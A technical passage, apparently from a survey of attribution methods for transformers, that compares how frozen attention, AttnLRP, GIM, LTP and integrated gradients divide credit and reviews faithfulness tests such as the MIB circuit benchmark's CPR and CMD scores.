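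Arras and colleagues prove that the softmax rule is the same as gradient times input, so its attributions also vanish in both cases above. With scores of 10, 10 and 0, the values receive half the output and the weights receive the other half, 0.25 for each of the first two positions. The first two raw scores get 0.00006 each, because the implicit bias absorbs almost all of the 0.5 that reached the weights.

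Another weakness of gradient times input is that adding the same number to every raw score changes how it divides the credit, even though the attention weights stay the same. For raw scores of 2 and 0 with values of 1 and 0, it assigns the raw scores credits of 0.21 and 0. Raw scores of 12 and 10 produce identical attention, but the credits become 1.26 and −1.05, which still sum to 0.21. Such a shift occurs whenever all the keys share a component that has a nonzero dot product with the query. Freezing avoids the problem because it never uses the raw scores.

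### GIM's altered softmax gradient

Edin and colleagues designed GIM to estimate what would happen if several attention scores changed together. GIM leaves the forward pass unchanged, but in the backward pass it recomputes the softmax at a temperature of 2, dividing every raw score by 2. This flattens the attention weights, so positions with almost no weight count for more in the sum of differences.

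In the example, the scores become 5, 5 and 0, and the third position's weight rises from 0.00002 to 0.0034. The expression pⱼ · Σpₖ(gⱼ − gₖ) for the first score rises nearly 150-fold, from 0.00001 to 0.0017. Multiplying by the score of 10 and adding the results for the first two positions gives about 0.03. Resetting both scores to zero lowers the output by 0.33, so the estimate is still only about a tenth of the true change. Edin and colleagues developed the method by experiment and chose the temperature from results on one model and two datasets. In real models, they found the method tracked the effect of ablating two scores together more closely than the plain gradient did.

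GIM also freezes the normalisation and applies the half rule to three products: weights and values, queries and keys, and the two sides of each gated MLP. To see how much each part mattered, Edin and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured comprehensiveness, the drop in the model's prediction when the highest-scoring tokens are missing. These are the results for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions:

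| Version | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Without the altered softmax gradient | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Without frozen normalisation | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Without the half rule | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

The altered softmax gradient made the least difference in all three models. Removing it restored the plain softmax gradient, not frozen attention, so this experiment doesn't show whether freezing would have done worse.

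Edin and colleagues accept that the joint effect isn't always the right target. It matters when an upstream change would alter several competing scores, but the individual effect matters when the change would alter only one. GIM assumes that every change affects all the competing scores, because tracing which scores an early component reaches becomes impractical in a deep network.

### Dividing credit between queries, keys and values

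Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP) makes the division of credit an explicit choice. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, start from the output matrix's vector for the predicted token and carry it backward through the network. The method appeared earlier as *Dual Path Attribution*. At each head, LTP adds three paths, with weights μ that sum to 1:

μ_Q · (query path) + μ_K · (key path) + μ_V · (value path)

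The value path treats the attention weights as constants. The query and key paths use the softmax derivative. For a query at position i and a key at position j, it is

δᵢⱼ = pᵢⱼ · (vⱼ − v̄ᵢ) · λ

where v̄ᵢ is the head's average value under its attention weights and λ is the gradient at the head's output. A position therefore gets credit for attracting attention only if its value differs from the average in a direction that matters to the answer. The MLP has two paths as well, one through each side of the gated product.

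By default, the value path gets a weight (μ_V) of 0.5, and the query and key paths get 0.25 each. Applying the half rule twice produces the same split, so at an attention head the default is AttnLRP's rule in gradient form. Setting μ_V to 1 gives frozen attention.

Jantsch and colleagues took their softmax rule from AttnLRP because it was stable, and accepted the loss of completeness. On 200 factual prompts, the implicit biases absorbed about 2.3 per cent of the credit in each layer. These small losses added up to a large one by the input, where the normalised gap between the scores and the logit was 0.73, compared with 1.01 for gradient times input.

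### Results on Llama 3.1 8B

Jantsch and colleagues tested token scores by replacing the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens with zeros and measuring the probability of the correct next token. They call this measure disruption, and lower is better. They also measured recovery by keeping only the highest-scoring tokens, and here higher is better. The table gives recovery minus disruption for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each measured as the area under a curve.

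| Method | Factual completion | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |
| IG | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| DePass | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
| Average attention weight | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |

LTP beat IG and DePass on all three tasks, though not in every model. Its lead was largest on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. When the answer was in a passage, the average attention weight did almost as well without a backward pass. DePass did better than LTP on factual completion in Qwen3-4B, and the average attention weight did better than LTP on film reviews in Llama 2 7B. The comparison left out AttnLRP, the method closest to LTP.

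LTP took 129 seconds on the passage questions, while DePass and activation patching each took about an hour and a half. On IOI, its scores for the 1,024 heads correlated at 0.80 with exact patching effects, and 14 of its top 20 heads matched those from patching. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, which Jantsch and colleagues attribute to the roughly 900 heads with negligible effects.

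### What happens when attention is frozen

LTP's path weights allow a direct test of the dispute, because adjusting them changes only how credit is divided. Jantsch and colleagues varied the value path's share, divided the rest equally between queries and keys, and kept the MLP split even. The scores are again recovery minus disruption.

| Value path's share | Tokens, film reviews | Heads and neurons, IOI |
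|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.78 | 54.07 |
| 0.2 | 26.74 | 60.52 |
| 0.5 | 38.26 | 87.74 |
| 1 (frozen attention) | 28.37 | 29.14 |

Freezing did worse than an even split on film reviews, but far better than ignoring the values. On IOI, it did worse than ignoring the values. The IOI answer depends on which of two names a head attends to, so freezing should do badly on this task. The default setting scored 30.17 on film reviews in the main comparison and 38.26 here, so scores can only be compared safely within each table.

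Other settings also affected the scores. With the value share held at 0.5, the IOI score was 91.82 when all the rest went to the keys and 49.87 when it all went to the queries. For tokens in film reviews, favouring the queries worked slightly better. Giving the gate 90 per cent of the MLP's credit instead of half raised the IOI score from 87.74 to 153.37. (Scores can exceed 100 because a model stripped of unhelpful components may be more confident than the full one.) An even split is therefore a reasonable default, but it can be far from the best for a particular task.

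The strongest evidence for freezing the attention weights comes from You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*. They masked each token in turn in BERT-base and compared the effects with attribution scores. On short film-review sentences, scores from frozen attention correlated with these effects at 0.52, and AttnLRP's at 0.22. On longer reviews, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.25. When they froze attention in only some layers, the middle and late layers gave the largest gains.

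Masking one token at a time is an imperfect standard for this dispute. When two words carry the same information, masking either one alone can have little effect, so a method that credits both would look wrong. When You and colleagues deleted tokens cumulatively in order of their scores, AttnLRP did slightly better on the short sentences and freezing did better on the long reviews.

You et al. also show that the half rule's scores depend on the order of multiplication. They built two softmax-free digit classifiers that computed the same function but multiplied queries, keys and values in different orders. AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of only 0.79. IG gave identical scores for both, but these correlated negatively (−0.37) with the effects of removing pixels.

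Arras and colleagues tested both rules on subject–verb agreement, using about 29,000 natural sentences. The table shows how often the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

| Model | Frozen attention | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 68.8% | 77.5% |
| BERT-large | 56.0% | 64.1% |
| GPT-2 Small | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 82.3% | 77.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 69.0% | 88.4% |
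| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.7% | 88.5% |

Freezing the attention weights did better than AttnLRP on GPT-2 but worse on BERT and Llama, and Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference. The test assumes that the model relies on the subject, when it might use other cues. On BERT-base, AttnLRP did better in this test and freezing did better in the masking test, so neither rule is best on both tests even for a single model.

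These results favour sending some credit through the softmax when finding components in tasks like IOI. For scoring tokens, the choice depends on the model and the test. Freezing the attention weights can still work well for neurons, as Arora and colleagues' circuits for subject–verb agreement show.

### Explaining the attention separately

Another option is to keep attention frozen when tracing the output, then explain the attention separately. Raw scores are easier to explain than attention weights because a raw score is a dot product between a query and a key. If the vectors at the two positions are sums of features and the normalisation is fixed, the raw score is exactly a sum over pairs of features, one from each position.

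In the Alice example, suppose the query position has features for "Alice" and "asks for a city", and the "Oslo" position has features for "belongs to Alice" and "is a city". The two matching pairs might contribute 6 and 3 to the raw score, and the two mismatched pairs 1 and 0, for a total of 10. Removing either feature in the pair that contributes 6 removes all of that contribution, so the credit goes to the pair as a whole. The half rule would instead divide it between the query and the key.

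*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses feature pairs to explain attention patterns and adds the results to Anthropic's attribution graphs, which had previously taken attention as given. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) looks instead for small subspaces in which queries and keys align to produce high scores. In language models, it finds subspaces for categories of meaning and for binding, which links items that belong together.

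A high raw score doesn't guarantee much attention, because other positions may score higher still. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, therefore explain the attention weight itself. Their method, ACC++, traces one head attending from one token to another:

1. Write the residual vector at the chosen position as the sum of what each earlier component added.
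2. Split each component's contribution along the directions that the head's combined query–key matrix reads. Each piece is a candidate signal.
3. Use IG to score how much each signal contributes to the attention weight.
4. Remove the highest-scoring signals one at a time until the attention weight falls below a threshold.

ACC++ does this for both the query and the key side, then repeats it for the earlier heads it finds. Integrating along a path handles cases where one score dominates. Explaining a weight also avoids the cancellation between positions that share the attention. With raw scores of 10, 10 and 0, the first weight has a slope of 0.25 with respect to its own score, while the output's slope is about 0.00001. But the large slope explains only why the head attends to that position. It doesn't show that the output depends on it, and here the output barely does.

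An earlier version of the method used a linear function in place of the softmax and treated components and directions separately. Changing both reduced the average circuit for IOI in Gemma-2 2B from 7,086 edges to 215. Franco and colleagues also had a language model describe each signal from the text that activates it most strongly. By their statistical test, 63 per cent of the signals in GPT-2 Small had a meaningful description, but only 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B did. When they ran IOI in four languages, the circuits shared many components, but the signals between them were often specific to one language.

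## What a correct total does and does not guarantee

At the product of attention weights and values, the half rule and freezing both conserve total credit, so completeness is no reason to prefer one over the other. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) proves a general version of this. When a backward pass reaches a product, it can multiply the gradient to one factor by a and the gradient to the other by b. If both factors conserve credit themselves, the total stays correct whenever a + b = 1. The half rule sets both numbers to 0.5 and freezing sets one to 0 and the other to 1, but 3 and −2 would also keep the total correct.

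Completeness is the main theoretical argument for IG, frozen gradients and secant slopes, but alone it hardly constrains the individual scores. A method that gave the whole output to the first word of every prompt would satisfy it. Linearity narrows the choice. If the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, a complete and linear method must give each input the change in its own function. Such methods can disagree only when inputs interact, as they do throughout a transformer.

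### One product, several divisions

The product 1 · 2 · 3 is pure interaction, because resetting any factor to zero makes the output zero. With a zero baseline, each division in this table sums to 6.

| Method | Score of 1 | Score of 2 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Half rule or secant slopes, computing (1 · 2) · 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Half rule or secant slopes, computing 1 · (2 · 3) | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
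| Freezing the first two factors | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Averaging two opposite orders of change | 3 | 0 | 3 |

For IG, the derivative with respect to the first factor at a fraction α of the path is 2α · 3α = 6α², which averages 2 over the path. The first factor's value is 1, so it scores 2, and the other two factors also score 2. The half rule works one multiplication at a time. In (1 · 2) · 3, the last factor and the inner product each receive 3, and the inner product's share is split equally, so the first two factors receive 1.5 each.

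The last row uses a construction that Liang and colleagues apply to the running-memory layers of Qwen3.5-9B. It changes the factors from baseline to real value one at a time, does the same in the opposite order, and averages the results. A product that starts from zero stays at zero until its last factor changes, so that factor gets all the credit. The middle factor gets nothing because it is never last in either order. For ordinary attention and gated MLPs, Liang and colleagues instead split the credit for each product equally among its factors. They say their slopes hold "under the chosen allocation rules".

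The disagreement between the two groupings depends on how far the baseline is from the input. With secant slopes, (x₁ · x₂) · x₃ multiplies the change in x₁ by the average of x₂ times the average of x₃. The other grouping multiplies it by the average of x₂x₃. Over two runs, these differ by Δx₂Δx₃/4, so the two scores for x₁ differ by

Δx₁ · Δx₂ · Δx₃ / 4

With a zero baseline, this is 6/4 = 1.5, the gap in the table. Halving all three changes would divide the gap by 8, so a contrasting prompt that leaves most activations nearly unchanged gives a much smaller gap than a zero baseline does.

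More axioms can narrow the choice of method further. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom, 2023) notes that later papers found counterexamples to the original claims that IG is unique. It shows that IG is the only method in a certain class that satisfies completeness, linearity, a zero score for irrelevant inputs, and symmetric monotonicity. Roughly, the last axiom requires that if the model's slope in one input is everywhere at least as large as its slope in another, the first input must score at least as much per unit of change. For someone who rejects that axiom, a correct total alone is no reason to accept the way IG divides it among the inputs.

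### Does the order of multiplication matter?

The half rule and secant slopes violate implementation invariance, because they give different scores for the two groupings even though both compute the same function. Plain gradient times input gives each factor of 1 · 2 · 3 a score of 6 in either grouping, because the chain rule gives the same derivative. The half rule halves that score at every product between the output and the factor. The factor 1 gets 1.5 in the grouping where it passes through two products and 3 in the grouping where it passes through one.

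The problem is older than transformers. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) gives an example of two networks that compute the same function but get different scores from DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, while IG gives both the same scores. Sundararajan and colleagues object to such differences because a network often has more parameters than its function needs. Training might reach either of two equivalent settings depending on its starting point, and the explanation would then depend on the starting point too.

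You et al. extended the objection to AttnLRP's rule for products, using 2 · 3 · 4. The rule gives scores of 6, 6 and 12 or 12, 6 and 6, depending on how the factors are grouped. They compare these with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output falls when one input is removed. Setting any factor to zero lowers the output by 24, so the leave-one-out scores are equal under either grouping. But they sum to 72, three times the output, so no method whose scores sum to the output could match them exactly. You et al. therefore compare methods by correlation, which ignores the overall scale.

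You et al. tested this in trained networks, using the softmax-free digit classifiers described earlier. AttnLRP's scores changed with the order of multiplication, and their correlation with leave-one-out was close to zero for both orders (0.07 and −0.07). IG's scores did not change, but their correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37. You et al. conclude that implementation invariance is necessary but not sufficient. However, they rescaled each example's scores to sum to one, which reverses every sign if the original total is negative, and this may have affected IG's negative correlation.

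The softmax in ordinary attention prevents reordering the products, so the digit experiment is not direct evidence about language models. The table adds IG and deletion scores to the earlier BERT-base results on film reviews. The deletion gap, where larger is better, is the difference between the results of deleting the lowest-scoring tokens first and deleting the highest-scoring ones first.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, short reviews | Long reviews | Deletion gap, short reviews | Long reviews |
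|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| IG | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Frozen attention | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

IG has the strongest guarantees of the three attribution methods but the worst results. Its scores didn't resemble leave-one-out scores, despite having a correct total and implementation invariance. However, leave-one-out had a smaller deletion gap than AttnLRP and frozen attention on both datasets. Part of the difference on long reviews may be because the deletion test removed blocks of 16 tokens, while leave-one-out removed single tokens. Even so, a low correlation with leave-one-out doesn't prove that a method is wrong.

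You et al. argue that the softmax rule causes much of AttnLRP's disagreement with leave-one-out. When they froze attention in only the last six of BERT's twelve layers, the correlation between the two methods on short reviews rose to 0.55, slightly higher than when they froze it in every layer.

How much implementation invariance matters depends on what the scores are for. A circuit is a claim about how one particular network works, so its scores should depend on the implementation. But people usually read token scores as facts about the model's behaviour. Within one model the order of operations is fixed, so token scores for different prompts remain comparable. Comparing them between two architectures is riskier, since a difference could come from the implementation alone.

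### Integrating through a normalisation layer

Freezing and IG can also give different scores for a single operation. In the earlier RMSNorm example, with h = (3, 4), ε = 0.00001, a zero baseline and the first normalised entry as the output F, freezing gives scores of 0.849 and 0, while IG gives 4.49 and −3.65.

The size of IG's scores follows from RMSNorm's scale invariance. Apart from ε, F(αh) = F(h) for every positive α. Differentiating both sides with respect to hᵢ gives

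∂F/∂hᵢ (αh) = (1/α) · ∂F/∂hᵢ (h)

The gradient therefore grows as the path approaches zero. If sᵢ is the plain gradient-times-input score at h, the part of the path from α₀ to 1 contributes

sᵢ · ∫ dα/α = sᵢ · ln(1/α₀)

Here the plain scores are 0.543 and −0.543. Without ε, α₀ could go all the way to zero and both scores would be infinite. With m for the mean square of the entries, 12.5, the constant ε stops the growth once α falls to about √(ε/m), or 0.0009. For small ε, carrying out the integral gives the second entry a score of

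−0.543 · [ln(2√(m/ε)) − 1] = −0.543 · 6.71 = −3.65

Each hundredfold reduction in ε adds 1.25 to the first entry's score and subtracts 1.25 from the second's, while the total barely moves.

The output reaches 99 per cent of its final value in the first 0.6 per cent of the path. After that it hardly changes, but the two scores keep growing in opposite directions, and the second entry gains about three-quarters of its score in this later part. A coarse sum of fifty evenly spaced steps, with the gradient taken at the end of each, misses the beginning of the path and gives scores of 2.44 and −2.44. A completeness check would catch this error, because the total is 0.002 instead of 0.849. Scores of 4.49 and −3.65 would pass the check because their total is correct.

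The zero baseline only partly explains the disagreement. The next table adds a baseline of (4, 3), which has the same length as h. The last column shows the effect of resetting each entry to its baseline value while keeping the other unchanged.

| Baseline | Freezing | IG | Effect of resetting each entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.849, 0 | 4.49, −3.65 | 0.849, −0.566 |
| (4, 3) | −0.283, 0 | −0.142, −0.140 | −0.151, −0.151 |

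Freezing and IG both give the correct total in both rows; freezing does so in the second because the length doesn't change. With a baseline of zero, the frozen scores are much closer than IG's to the effects of resetting. With a baseline of (4, 3), IG's scores are nearly right for both entries, while freezing gives one entry all the credit for a change that both produced.

Calling frozen gradients an approximation to IG is therefore misleading. An approximation should get closer as the computation becomes more precise, but adding integration steps moves IG towards 4.49 and −3.65, not towards the frozen scores. The difference also grows without limit as ε shrinks. The single-gradient formula for IG from Hesse and colleagues doesn't apply here, because it divides by the function's degree, and RMSNorm has degree 0. Yao and colleagues found a large overlap between RelP's and IG's top neurons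 in Pythia-1B, but a correct total doesn't guarantee such an overlap.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) makes a broader case against relying on totals. It examines whether a user can tell from an attribution score how the model's output will change if a feature changes slightly. For example, a rejected loan applicant might want to know whether a higher credit score would help.

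Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including IG and SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. In a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, both conditions together force the score of feature j, measured from a single baseline x′, to be

fⱼ(xⱼ) − fⱼ(x′ⱼ)

A correct total depends on the function's values at only two points, the baseline and the input. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. One model computes f(x) = x, and another computes g(x) = 11x/9 up to x = 0.9 and 2 − x after that. Both go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so x gets an attribution of 1 in both. But raising x slightly from 1 increases f and decreases g.

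The theorem assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions like g. ReLU networks of moderate size are rich enough. Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any local behaviour and any score, some model in the class has both. Therefore, no test based on the scores can guarantee better results than random guessing across all the models in the class.

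This is a worst-case result, and trained networks might avoid the worst case. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used the scores to infer the direction of a feature's local effect and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and 20-step IG were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images it was also close to random.

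Whether the theorem applies to a single-pass method depends on the method. Bilodeau and colleagues define an attribution method as depending only on the model's function, the baseline and the input. The half rule and secant slopes also depend on the order of operations, so they fall outside the definition. This exclusion matters little, because the proof uses completeness only for functions of one variable, where that variable receives the whole total. Secant slopes give x a score of 1 in any network that computes f or g.

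Frozen gradients have the same problem if the network has no biases. Take two SiLU neurons that read the same input, x = 1, with weights of −2 and −0.736. Both output −0.238, and freezing gives x a score of −0.238 for each. But a small increase in x raises the first neuron's output and lowers the second's. Plain gradient times input gives 0.182 and −0.120, which have the right signs.

When a network has biases, freezing can avoid the problem by giving up completeness. A ReLU network can compute g as 11x/9 − (20/9) · ReLU(x − 0.9). At x = 1, freezing gives x a score of −1, which correctly indicates that g is falling, and gives the bias a score of 2. The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which isn't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always detect whether the output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes in a feature.

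We can still use a score to estimate the effect of resetting an activation to its baseline, which is the usual question in circuit research. In a model without interactions, the formula above equals the patching effect exactly, but completeness doesn't guarantee this when there are interactions. In the earlier example where either of two inputs was enough, IG gave each input 1/2, although resetting either one alone changed nothing.

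For local questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. They estimate that about 20,000 evaluations would be enough to detect, with over 90 per cent sensitivity, whether a 5 per cent change in any of ten features moves the output by more than 1 per cent. The estimate assumes a limit on how steep the function can be.

### Completeness as a guard

Defenders of completeness can reply that they never meant it to determine how the total is divided. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "a sanity check that the attribution method is somewhat comprehensive in its accounting". Ali and colleagues wanted conservation because, without it, an explanation can over- or under-represent some attention heads. Mehri and colleagues also use completeness to find mistakes in their code.

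This is a reasonable defence, because the errors it guards against can change a ranking. Doubling every score would leave the order the same, but the doubling at gated MLPs that Arora and colleagues correct with the half rule affects some paths more than others. Without the half rule, if two tokens contributed equally, one directly and the other through three gated MLPs, the second would score eight times as much as the first. Checking the total at each operation, as relevance propagation does, finds such errors more reliably than checking only the final sum, where a loss at one layer can cancel a gain at another.

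Some researchers guard against counting credit twice without requiring a correct overall total. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) uses RelP to trace how edits to a model's reasoning affect its output. It halves the signal at multiplicative gates to prevent double-counting and freezes the normalisation factors. But for attention it uses the ordinary backward pass, which does not conserve credit.

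Mehri and colleagues' results on image transformers also suggest that the repairs matter more than the final sum. They removed the highest-scoring parts of each image first and measured how much the classifier's accuracy fell, giving each method a higher score for a larger drop. Averaged over four datasets, IG scored 36.6 and gradient times input scored 37.0, which freezing with the half rule raised only to 38.1. The same repairs raised FullGrad+ from 48.1 to 62.8, the best average in the comparison. FullGrad+ adds up gradient-times-input scores from every layer, along with scores for the biases, so it counts the same credit many times and its total does not equal the output.

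## Which test of faithfulness counts

FullGrad+ works well on images, but whether that makes it a good method depends on what the scores are for. Researchers call scores faithful when they match what the model does, but they test this by comparing the scores with three different things: the effect of patching one component, the behaviour that remains when only a small circuit is kept, and the drop in the answer's probability when the highest-scoring tokens are removed.

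A method can do well on one test of faithfulness and badly on another, so the right test depends on the claim. For a claim that patching a certain head would lower a logit by 2, the test is whether the method estimates single effects accurately. A claim that 50 heads are enough for a task calls for a circuit test, and a claim about which sentence of a contract an answer came from calls for a token test.

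### When components back each other up

Suppose a model's logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Components A and B back each other up, so either one alone adds 3, and both together also add 3. Components C and D each add 0.5 independently. For IG, let the joint contribution of A and B be 3 · (1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)), where a and b go from 0 on the corrupted prompt to 1 on the clean one.

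| Component | Drop when patched alone | IG score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.5 |
| B | 0 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Now build a circuit from two components and corrupt the other two.

| How the pair is chosen | Circuit | Behaviour kept |
|---|---|---|
| Largest effects when patched alone | C and D | 25% |
| Largest IG scores | A and B | 75% |
| Trying every pair | A and C, or any other pair with one backup | 87.5% |

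Exact patching is perfect on the first target by definition, but here it picks the worst possible pair. IG overstates the effect of patching A or B alone but finds a much better circuit. It still gives one of the circuit's places to the redundant second backup, as would any method that scores interchangeable components equally.

### The MIB benchmark and its two scores

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, gives circuit methods a shared test. Its circuit track has 12 pairs of model and task. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and the tasks are IOI, addition, subtraction, a multiple-choice task about the colour of an object, and two sets of school science questions called ARC. The test works as follows:

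1. Score every edge, or every head and MLP block, with the method under test.
2. Build circuits of ten sizes from the top of the ranking, from 0.1 per cent of the model to all of it.
3. Give everything outside the circuit its value on a contrasting prompt, and measure the logit difference.
4. Rescale this so that the full model has a faithfulness of 1 and an empty circuit has 0.

If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a fraction k of the model, the benchmark's two scores are

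CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. The benchmark ranks edges by their signed scores for CPR and by the absolute values of those scores for CMD (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*).

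CPR and CMD diverge when some components work against the right answer. If three components add 3, 2 and −1, the full model's logit difference is 4, but a circuit with only the first two reaches 5, so its faithfulness is 1.25. This raises CPR and worsens CMD. A circuit that does the task better than the model is not an accurate picture of the model, although Edin and colleagues consider CMD flawed because it penalises a method for correctly identifying the harmful component. CPR mainly tests whether a method can separate helpful components from harmful ones, while CMD tests whether the circuit behaves like the full model.

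Nikankin and colleagues found a trade-off between CPR and CMD when they discarded edges with inconsistent EAP-IG scores. Across ten samples of prompts, 9.1 per cent of GPT-2's edges on IOI scored positive in some samples and negative in others. On IOI in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, discarding inconsistent edges improved CPR from 2.26 to 2.62 but worsened CMD from 0.025 to 0.285.

Both scores also give little weight to small circuits. Half the area comes from circuits containing 50 to 100 per cent of the model, and less than 1 per cent comes from circuits containing less than 1 per cent of it. A random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25 simply because the largest circuit is the whole model.

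### A near tie on Llama 3.1

Arora and colleagues tested RelP on the benchmark's Llama 3.1 tasks and took the results for EAP and EAP-IG from the original MIB paper. The table gives CMD scores for these three methods and for GIM, whose scores come from Edin and colleagues. EAP-IG here is the version that blends the inputs.

| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | Average |
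|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| GIM | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

RelP scores level with EAP in Arora and colleagues' table, although they call it the best method on the benchmark. They also reported only the best of several RelP variants, which gives it a slight advantage.

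A near tie like this is weak evidence that the methods are equally good. On IOI and arithmetic, all four methods score within 0.01 of perfect, so those tasks can't separate them. On the other three tasks, their ranking varies. The benchmark also treats a whole MLP block as one component, so it can't test the neuron circuits on which RelP had its clearest lead over IG.

CPR separates the methods much more clearly on the same five tasks. Averaging the task scores that Edin and colleagues report gives 0.80 for EAP, 1.23 for EAP-IG and 1.66 for GIM, the reverse of their order by CMD. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at telling positive contributions from negative ones. CMD's ranking ignores the sign, so getting it right doesn't improve a method's CMD score.

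Scores from different papers are hard to compare even on the same benchmark. On IOI in Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20 in Edin and colleagues' table and 5.62 in Nikankin and colleagues' baseline.

### GIM's split record

Across the benchmark, GIM averaged a CPR of 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for EAP, and it beat both on every model and task. On CMD, it tied with EAP-IG at 0.07.

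Zhang and Wang got almost the opposite result when they compared GIM's scores with the effects of patching single heads. GIM was significantly worse than the plain gradient on 12 of 13 model–task pairs. On IOI in GPT-2, the error for the five most important heads rose from 18 per cent of the full range of effects with the plain gradient to 55 per cent with GIM. On factual recall in Llama 3.1 8B, GIM found 24 per cent of the true top five heads, compared with 46 per cent for the plain gradient.

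These results are compatible, because GIM estimates joint effects. If two components can compensate for each other, GIM should give both a high score, and those scores count as errors in a test that patches only one component at a time. Zhang and Wang accept that their result doesn't count against GIM as a way to find circuits.

Some of the gap may come from how they ran the test. They describe their version of GIM only as a change to the softmax gradient, and don't mention GIM's frozen normalisation or half rule. The choice of heads also mattered. In a smaller comparison on Pythia-410M, they took the median error over heads instead of looking at the top five, and GIM did better than the plain gradient, with a median error of 2.6 per cent against 4.4 per cent.

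The benchmark also has results for exact patching of single edges, though only in three settings because exact patching needs so many runs. These are the CPR scores from Edin and colleagues.

| Setting | Exact patching | EAP | EAP-IG | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 2.30 | 1.20 | 1.85 | 2.24 |
| IOI, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.21 | 0.26 | 1.63 | 2.02 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 2.47 |

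In both Qwen settings, EAP-IG and GIM found better circuits than the exact effects that EAP approximates did. This is the strongest evidence that the first two targets differ in real models, not only in made-up examples.

Better estimates of single effects can still accompany better circuits. Zhang and Wang ran their multi-step curvature correction on six of the benchmark's settings, and it beat EAP and EAP-IG on both CPR and CMD in five. The exception was IOI in Gemma 2 2B, where EAP had the lowest CPR but the best CMD. Accuracy alone can't explain the gains, however, because the correction's CPR in the two Qwen settings was 1.76 and 1.33, well above the scores for exact patching.

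On the token target, GIM's main rival is AttnLRP. Edin and colleagues compared the two on five Llama and Qwen models and six datasets, 30 comparisons in all. On comprehensiveness, which is measured by deleting the top tokens, GIM was ahead in 17, tied in 4 and behind in 9. On sufficiency, the drop in the prediction when only the top tokens remain, it was ahead in 21 and behind in 5. GIM's lead here is modest and far smaller than its lead on CPR.

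### Learning the ranking

Nikankin and colleagues also replaced the benchmark's simple procedure for assembling circuits with a solver that finds the connected circuit with the highest total score. Total scores rose, but the circuits were barely more faithful. This suggests that the scores, rather than the assembly procedure, limit faithfulness.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn the scores by training them on the circuit test itself. (The first author also led the study of neuron circuits with RelP.) The method leaves the model's weights alone and works as follows:

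1. Give each component a score of 0.
2. Pick a prompt pair and a random budget k, which is the number of components to keep.
3. Turn the scores sᵢ into weights αᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c), with c chosen so that the weights sum to k.
4. Run the model with each component's output set to αᵢ times its computed value plus (1 − αᵢ) times its value on the contrasting prompt.
5. Backpropagate from the logit difference to the scores, and change them so as to increase it.
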